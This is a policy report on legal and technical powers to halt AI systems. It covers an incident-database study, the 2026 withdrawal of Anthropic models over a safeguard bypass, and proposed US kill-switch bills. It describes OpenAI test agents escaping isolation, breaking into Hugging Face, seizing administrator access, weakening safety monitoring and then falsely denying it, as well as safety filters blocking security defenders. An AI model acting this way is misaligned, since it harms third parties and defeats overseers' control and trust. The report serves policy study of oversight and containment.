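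Lawmakers' reasons for choosing this point of control are less certain. Convenience is a plausible one, because a model has one developer, a measurable amount of training computation and a release date, while its customers may start millions of runs, too many for any regulator to inspect. But a regulator can enforce a limit on runs without inspecting them, by checking that a company has built the limit into its software, as with the EU's cap on trading algorithms.

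The texts also show that lawmakers treated oversight as a job for a person. The EU AI Act requires deployers to assign competent overseers, and South Korea's AI Framework Act places a similar requirement on providers of high-impact AI. It seems reasonable to infer that lawmakers who assumed someone would be watching saw little reason to limit how long a system may run unsupervised.

Perez considers human oversight the wrong starting point for a law on stopping, because a stop need not involve a person. Some aircraft have control systems that can override the crew, and a machine can halt itself first and call someone afterwards. Perez also draws on *Humans in the Loop* (2023), in which the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price urge policymakers to decide what a human overseer is for before requiring one. The overseer might be there to correct mistakes, to give reasons for a decision,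 or to be accountable for it. If policymakers don't decide, the overseer can become what other researchers call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame without real control. An example would be a night clerk watching an agent place orders faster than anyone can read them.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act touches on the alternative by referring to built-in operational constraints that a system cannot override. A cap on the number of orders an agent may place would fit that description, but the binding article leaves the choice of measures to the provider.

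### Federal override, China and the cost of supervision

American states have also had to consider whether the federal government would override their laws. In 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws proposed by a group of Republican senators. That December President Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge such laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Under the order, the federal government should leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and data centres.

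Many new laws on both subjects followed. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced states' choices, but that child safety and data centres would have attracted attention anyway. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025.

There is no clear evidence that the funding threat deterred states from passing AI laws. States without a new AI law had more broadband money at stake on average ($921 million) than states with one ($742 million), as one would expect if the threat had worked. But the difference depends on California, which had not yet passed an AI law in 2026. If California passes one, as Brennen expects, the averages become $780 million for states without a law and $874 million for states with one.

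Opponents of broad AI laws explicitly cited competition with other countries. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market groups said laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act would stifle innovation and harm American competitiveness, and that critics warned against copying the EU. Colorado has since scaled its law back. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that broad proposals are even rarer in 2026 than before and that legislators prefer separate bills for particular harms.

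This helps to explain why no state copied the EU AI Act, including its stop button requirement. It doesn't explain why there was no short bill about stopping agents, since states preferred targeted measures of that kind. Federal override of state laws is also compatible with stop powers, since the FRONTIER Act would override some state laws and let the Commerce Department suspend a model. And American politics cannot explain why European and Asian law has no time limits.

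The cost of supervision that Gardhouse and colleagues describe would apply everywhere. If one person had to watch each agent, the heaviest users at OpenAI, who each run 71 agent-hours a day, would each need about nine eight-hour shifts of supervision a day. Few companies would use agents on those terms, so a government that wants the economic benefits has a reason not to require such supervision.

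Anthropic advised lawmakers against requiring approval of every action, but this doesn't show that the cost argument persuaded any of them. The argument is much weaker against a time limit than against constant supervision, because few runs last even an hour.

### The view that existing law is enough

Some scholars doubt that there is much of a gap to explain. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), the business law professor Desai and the computer scientist Riedl, both at Georgia Tech, reply to colleagues who want new regulation before agents cause havoc. They argue that existing technical controls and legal rules, with continued improvements in how developers train models, can keep agents within acceptable limits.

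Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as a buyer who signs contracts for a company. Desai and Riedl use it to identify what can go wrong in such arrangements. The agent may exceed its authority, serve a conflicting interest, or leave outsiders unsure what it is allowed to do. Desai and Riedl then look for engineering that prevents each problem. They do not want courts to apply agency law directly to software, because they think this would encourage people to treat programs as legal persons.

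Desai and Riedl's answer relies largely on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. The owner of the receiving program decides which requests to accept. One scholar worries that an agent might order a thousand pizzas, but a pizza chain can set its ordering system to refuse such an order or ask for confirmation. Desai and Riedl note that online shops already verify remote purchases and deal with bots, in a US market worth more than $1 trillion.

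They also rely on value alignment, which means training a model to behave as its users and society would want. They would extend that training to cover loyalty and conflicts of interest, and would have agents explain themselves so that users can prevent or correct mistakes. They accept that this is hard, because the more an agent's surroundings change, the harder it is to specify fully what it should do.

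Liability also gives companies a reason to limit their software, even if no AI law requires it, because they may have to pay for its mistakes. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

This argument is fairly convincing for the food wholesaler. A supplier's website could flag an order for 24 times the intended number of jars, contract law can settle who pays for the jam, and the wholesaler will probably set a spending cap before using the agent again, so there seems to be little reason for a regulator to get involved.

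The case is weaker for an agent that works inside a company's own systems, where there may be no outside business to refuse a request. Interfaces can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared repository that they were supposed to be able to read but not modify.

Companies don't have to use the available controls, either. OWASP, a project that catalogues software security risks, ranks "excessive agency", which means giving a system more permission or autonomy than its task needs, among the leading risks of applications built on language models. The recommended remedies are narrow permissions and human approval. Both are ordinary engineering, but Perez points out that neither halts a system already running. Outsiders often cannot tell what precautions a company has taken. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, 25 had no published results from internal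 safety tests.

Liability depends on finding the responsible party and proving the cause, and the many-hands problem makes both difficult. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its systems until OpenAI traced them to its own test.

Existing law therefore works best where the company that runs an agent bears most of the loss, or where the agent's victims can identify that company and wait for compensation. It offers much less to a third party while an agent is damaging their systems. Hugging Face had to stop the intrusion on its own, and even a successful lawsuit would only have compensated it afterwards.

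## How harmful AI systems were stopped, up to autumn 2026

In about four out of five reported cases of harm from AI, nothing stopped the system. The rest were usually stopped by a decision of a company, a regulator or a court, and seldom by a switch built into the system. In the summer of 2026, the US government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn about a day after it heard of a weakness in one of them. That same summer, OpenAI let a series of tests continue for weeks after the first warning signs, and its agents broke into another company's computer systems.

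### What 1,213 incidents show

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part. Perez used 80 incidents from the May 2026 version to develop the method and studied the other 1,400.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified every incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements between them by rules fixed in advance, and personally decided those that involved agentic systems or physical harm. Excluding the 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental left 1,213.

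Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents. In the other 241, companies withdrew the system 76 times, regulators or governments ordered a halt 58 times, courts did so 41 times, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off 34 times. A built-in technical cut-off, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch, stopped the other 32. Those 32 cases make up 13% of the stops and less than 3% of all the incidents.

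In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began posting racist messages. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

It isn't always clear whether a response was a stop or a late reaction. In 2016, a security robot hit a small child in a California shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Perez calculates that deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share with no stop from 80% to about 86%.

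Perez found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. The table shows what was missing when nothing stopped the system. The last column covers agentic systems, including vehicles and robots.

| Why nothing stopped the system | All incidents | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 47 |
| Nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 | 5 |
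| The technology did not exist | 126 | 30 |
| Total | 972 | 82 |

Where authority was lacking, usually nobody could make the people running a system turn it off. American courts used COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in bail and sentencing decisions for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Anyone using it could have stopped, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

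For agentic systems the balance reverses, with technology missing in 30 cases and authority missing in five. This is weaker evidence about AI agents than it looks, because only six of the 30 cases involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots, and many of these would have needed better sensors or faster hazard detection.

The 47 in the first row, calculated by subtraction from Perez's other figures, may matter more. In over half of the agentic cases where nothing stopped the system, somebody could have stopped it but didn't, compared with about a third for all incidents.

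Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that only produce an output. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because these machines are more dangerous. Part of the reason is probably that many agentic systems are cars, whose makers need permits that a regulator can suspend, while a company that sells a purchasing agent needs no such permit.

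Only two incidents involved an AI system resisting being stopped, a behavior that worries many AI safety researchers. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### How far to trust the numbers

The database contains only reported cases. An operator who halts a system before it does damage has little reason to tell anyone, so the true share of successful stops is probably higher than 20%. The reports also lean towards recent harms, and half of them date from 2024 or later.

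The two models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but about whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was a modest 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, although it tends to look low when most cases fall into one category.

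Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which both models had agreed and changed the coding of five. Because Perez deliberately chose hard cases, this isn't an error rate for the whole set, but the changes do show that the two models can make the same mistake. The models were less consistent about how autonomous a system was than about what stopped it, so the agentic column is less reliable than the rest.

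The figure of 506 depends heavily on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps. Perez did so because victims mainly lacked a legal remedy that works across borders. But Perez acknowledges that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible either, so one could reasonably move many of these cases to the technical row. There is also no measure of how well the two models agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical.

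I would therefore rely much more on the broad finding that built-in cut-offs rarely stopped a harmful system than on the ratio of legal to technical gaps.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The database version that Perez used predates both events of the summer of 2026. The first began on 9 June, when Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about its plans several times before the release and heard no objection.

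Two days later, on Thursday evening, Amazon called officials to say its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

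The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and complained that the order gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that every other model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it shared the report, also thought the government's response was out of line with the findings.

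### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The government used export control law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

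It's unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A user in Paris sends a prompt and gets text back, while the model stays on the company's servers. US rules treat some disclosures to foreigners inside the country as exports, but only if the disclosure releases the technology. The department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

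The government's best reply is probably that access gives away the technology a little at a time through distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on huge numbers of another model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. People can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

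Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the authority is plausible because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, but its restrictions applied to every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

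### The staged return, and what a better stop would have changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards.

On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

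Perez points out that aviation has clearer procedures than AI law for returning a product to service. When the US regulator let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in 2020, it specified the corrections each aircraft needed first. Anthropic had to work out with officials what would satisfy them, and it noted afterwards that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass.

The directive was a fast and effective remote stop, but it was far too broad. Although it was about foreign nationals, it also cut off American users, including organisations using Mythos 5 for defence. Far fewer people would have lost access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Blocking only the disputed requests, as the new classifier later did, would have been narrower still.

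Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an agent whose software switches models automatically could have kept running. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for this kind of fallback and warned those that had built Fable 5 into their systems to expect interruptions.

A limit on unsupervised running time would have made no difference, because the government feared what people might ask the model to do, and asking it to find a software flaw takes only minutes. Closer oversight might have helped if officials had trusted it. Anthropic already kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, but the government wanted this bypass fixed or the model withdrawn.

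### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July case, agents acted without anyone directing them. OpenAI meant them to work separately and offline on a test of their hacking ability, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for help with the test.

The table combines the accounts in OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

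| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed, but its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced this to the test and advised that stopping it was not required |
| 4 to 7 July | Caused a shared service to fail | OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and restarted the tests |
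| 8 to 13 July | Got back online and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it out that week |
| 16 July | Had turned back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing its source |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 to 29 July | Lost access in stages | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and shut down the models involved |

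Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it used AI to sort through its security data. It closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The agents had gone from a first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert about this intrusion may not have reached anyone that quickly.

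Safeguards on other companies' models also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

The break-in was traced to its source four days after Hugging Face disclosed it and nine days after it began. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI staff connected the agents to the break-in three days later, after they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

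For the test, OpenAI had turned off many of the safeguards in its products to show what the models could do. The remaining safeguards were an isolated test environment, a tool that monitored the network for suspicious activity, and staff on call. The staff supervised the network more than the agents. On 27 June the tool detected suspicious activity, and the staff correctly traced it to the test but didn't treat it as a reason to stop.

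Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. Their investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The account of the 27 June decision and the shutdown after 19 July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

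### Whether a limit, a supervisor or a switch would have prevented it

A limit on running time would probably have reduced the damage. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and exchange messages with the others. Much of the extra time achieved nothing. Of the tasks that the agents discussed, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed that the scoring required more.

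But limiting each agent separately would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents in a different run found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. It would have been safer to limit the whole test and have a person decide whether to continue, although OpenAI did review the situation after the outage in early July and restarted the tests on 7 July.

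Closer oversight had a better chance of stopping the break-in. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand. In early experiments, its automated reviewer also flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. The company ran these checks afterwards, knowing what had happened, so the results probably overstate how well the tools would have worked. Still, some of the warning signs were hard to miss. One agent's reasoning described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Another paused before running code there, and a fellow agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. A rule that sent such requests to a person would have applied at that point.

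Giving a regulator the power to shut systems down remotely would have done little during the break-in, because until 20 July nobody knew which company to call. OpenAI's position on 27 June fits Perez's category of a stop that was available but not used quite well. A duty to halt a test once agents get around their isolation, with a named person responsible for deciding, would have been more useful than another shutdown mechanism.

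OpenAI was also slow to stop everything once it had decided to do so. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work using the family of models involved, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had since identified. This was ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI controlled the models, the agents' programs and the test environment. A regulator that orders a halt will probably need a way to check that it is complete.

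### The Medicare breach, weakened monitoring and California's lawsuit

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

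A government kill switch would not have helped during those three months, because officials did not know there was anything to stop. A time limit would have helped only if it had expired before the agent reached the portal. Requiring a person's approval before an agent enters an outside organisation's system would have been a more direct safeguard, if the program enforced it.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

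These cases pose a problem for every kind of rule. A time limit halts the agent but doesn't switch the monitoring back on. A remote stop depends on somebody noticing a problem, which requires monitoring. The false denial shows that asking the agent what it did can't replace monitoring. More supervision of the same kind wouldn't have helped much if the agent could change it. The better remedy is to keep the monitoring, like the count in an action limit, where the agent has no permission to alter it.

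California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports. The Los Angeles Times dates the suit to 16 November and reports its central allegation, that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The warnings of May and June are directly relevant to whether the attack was foreseeable. The suit came four months after the break-in, too late to stop it, but if the state wins, the next company whose on-call staff see agents probing a network will have a much stronger financial reason to end the test.

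## Proposals for shutdown powers since July 2026

Between July and early December 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several ways to halt a dangerous AI model. Most would give the power to a federal official, but one would leave it with the companies. Anthropic circulated a draft that would require a judge's order, and California officials recommended a state shutdown power. None of these proposals is law, and published accounts of them mention no limit on how long an agent may run before a person reviews its work.

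### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same sum but also counted computing operations. If the threshold is based only on cost, the same training run may fall below $100 million in a few years as computing gets cheaper. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct for this in the updates to definitions that the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

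The bill applies to a company only if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one
- it offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year

California's SB 53 also sets a $500 million threshold but counts all of a company's revenue. Under the Kill Switch Act, a large retailer or bank with a small AI business would be exempt.

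In the wholesaler example, the bill would probably apply to the AI developer, but the software company that runs the purchasing agent would almost certainly earn too little to be covered. The developer would therefore need a way to cut off the model, but the bill would not require anyone to have a way to stop the agent's program or cancel the order scheduled for five o'clock. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The bill would not change this for most organisations that use agents.

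The bill would require a company to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access to it, and shut it down completely. The company would also have to be able to suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern" that it or the secretary had identified as a risk. This last capability is probably the most useful for agents, because a developer could cut off one customer's malfunctioning agent and leave everyone else connected, whereas Anthropic's June withdrawal cut off every user.

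The bill would require the secretary to consider milder measures when writing the detailed rules, but not to adopt them. These measures include slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving an operation that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill requires the secretary to issue the binding rule within 90 days of enactment, but allows 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies might therefore need a working switch three months before the government advises them on what makes a good one. The bill also doesn't require anybody to test the switch, although the secretary could presumably add that to the rule.

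### When the government could order a halt

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An order would be possible only after the secretary had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
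- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by a system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario

The Kill Switch Act defines "loss of control", a term SB 53 leaves undefined, as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include altering safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

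This definition has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it might include the wholesaler's agent, which sought 400 cases of jam when the manager wanted 400 jars. The bill requires any shutdown order to be proportionate, which should rule one out for a mistake like this. But a company must report each covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, so developers would have to decide which of their customers' many small mishaps to report. The cases that OpenAI described in October, in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, fit the definition much better, though OpenAI could still argue that the agents had misread an instruction rather than acted without authorisation.

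The clause on emergency orders also requires that an incident has already "occurred", although evidence of a credible risk can justify milder measures under the framework that the secretary must consider for the rule. South Korea, by contrast, allows an emergency shutdown when harm is imminent. Three of the four kinds of incident require no death or damage, which narrows the difference. The difference would matter most if officials learned that a well-behaved model could help someone build a weapon.

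A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review. This verification requirement is one of the best parts of the bill, since OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down all the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

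The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The bill has no clause on lifting an order or restarting a system. A company that needed ten days to fix its model could not present the fix before the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration. Officials could presumably withdraw an order, but the bill sets no test for doing so and no date by which they must decide.

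The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for a violation involving an emergency order. A company with $500 million in annual AI revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so defying an emergency order for one day could cost it two weeks' revenue. A company with more than $7.3 billion takes in over $20 million a day, so it could keep a model running and still receive more than it paid in fines, although the attorney general could ask a court to intervene.

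Another clause could weaken the requirement to keep a working switch. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a switch failed in an emergency, the company could argue that it owed no penalty as long as it repaired the switch in that time.

### Whether the bill fits the incidents its sponsors cite

In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors presented the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face and to the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic's models in June. The draft is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. The break-in therefore can't have inspired the text, though it may have affected when the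 sponsors introduced the bill. The text also probably doesn't cover either event.

OpenAI would easily meet the revenue condition. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), however, one of the two models its agents used was an internal prototype. If lawyers applied the conditions separately to each model, the prototype would not meet the condition about offering the technology to others, because no customer could use it. The more natural reading is that OpenAI's commercial products bring the company under the bill, which then applies to all its expensive models. Adding a sentence on internal models to the bill would remove the ambiguity.

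The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) "or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test of their hacking ability.

The government could reply that the exclusion protects a test, not what agents do after they escape from it. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and an environment that lets agents reach the internet is hardly controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and if controlled tests count as red-teaming, that phrase could well cover less controlled tests. A court might accept either reading. An order would remain in force while the judges considered it, so the government could still act, but OpenAI would have a serious argument for overturning it.

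The question of whether to exclude laboratory tests from reporting rules is likely to come up again. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Developers need to be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting every instance, so some exclusion makes sense, but it could end when a system acts on anything outside the test environment.

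Even if the break-in counted as a covered incident, the 15-day reporting deadline would have been too long. If OpenAI had treated the suspicious network activity of 27 June as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, the report would have been due on 4 August, by which time OpenAI had shut down the last model involved.

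The bill fits the June events even less well. Officials worried about people misusing Fable 5. The model itself had not resisted a shutdown, concealed anything, killed anyone or pursued a goal of its own. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said the bill addresses models with "insufficient guardrails", but weak guardrails are not a covered incident. The government would probably have had to use export law again.

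### A button for companies, and guidelines for agents

The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to stop a system with its developer. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, said it would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, as News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports.

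Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action further. Lieu and Moran's bill largely avoids the problem for medical software, since few companies that make it earn $500 million from such a model.

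Kennedy's approach would require companies to build a shutdown switch but let them decide when to use it. It would therefore have been little help on 27 June, when OpenAI could have ended its test but saw no need to. It would help more with a developer that had never worked out how to stop its own models. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican in the House, introduced a separate bill with the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro.

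The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the standards agency NIST write guidelines on how organisations can discover and control AI agents. Despite its name, it is not a shutdown bill. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it on 9 September and introduced it in the House on 15 September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the guidelines would cover how to track agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether that falls within accepted uses.

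The shutdown bills depend on officials knowing whose agent they need to stop, and this bill does address that problem. If agents carried a reliable identity, the victim of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could find the responsible company in minutes. However, an agent that breaks into systems may also remove or forge its identity, and guidelines alone would not require anyone to use one.

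Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, wanted to add wording on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a broader safety bill, because of the break-in. Good containment would have prevented the escape, and Hugging Face would not have needed a shutdown order, so this may be a better response to the July incident than a shutdown switch.

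### Powers for the Commerce Department

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, gives its number as H.R. 9925. The bill came from a 269-page draft that its sponsors published in June and then split into 11 bills, so each could go to the committee responsible for its subject.

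The original FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it would let officials act before an incident, but only if they expected a catastrophe. They could probably justify an order about a model close to helping someone build a biological weapon, but it is much less clear that they could have justified one about the agents at Hugging Face, which caused no known deaths.

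The bill would also create an under secretary for AI security, who would license independent organisations to assess developers. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped it would get a hearing in November.

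By early December Trahan had published a revised version, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

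The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer would have to persuade the regulator, whereas usually the regulator has to find grounds for an order. The approval requirement does little by itself about a model that passes its tests but causes trouble six months later. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both proposals would rely on independent organisations to do the testing.

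Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy proposed the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Testing before internal use is important because OpenAI's prototype did its damage before any customer had access to it. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim for compensation.

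The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to a rule on unsupervised running. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could perhaps also limit unsupervised running by requiring a person to review a research agent's work after a certain number of hours or experiments. The draft sets no such interval, so this would be the agency's choice.

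The draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. For over a year, officials could order a halt without standards for judging when a model is unacceptably dangerous, and probably without evaluators to advise them.

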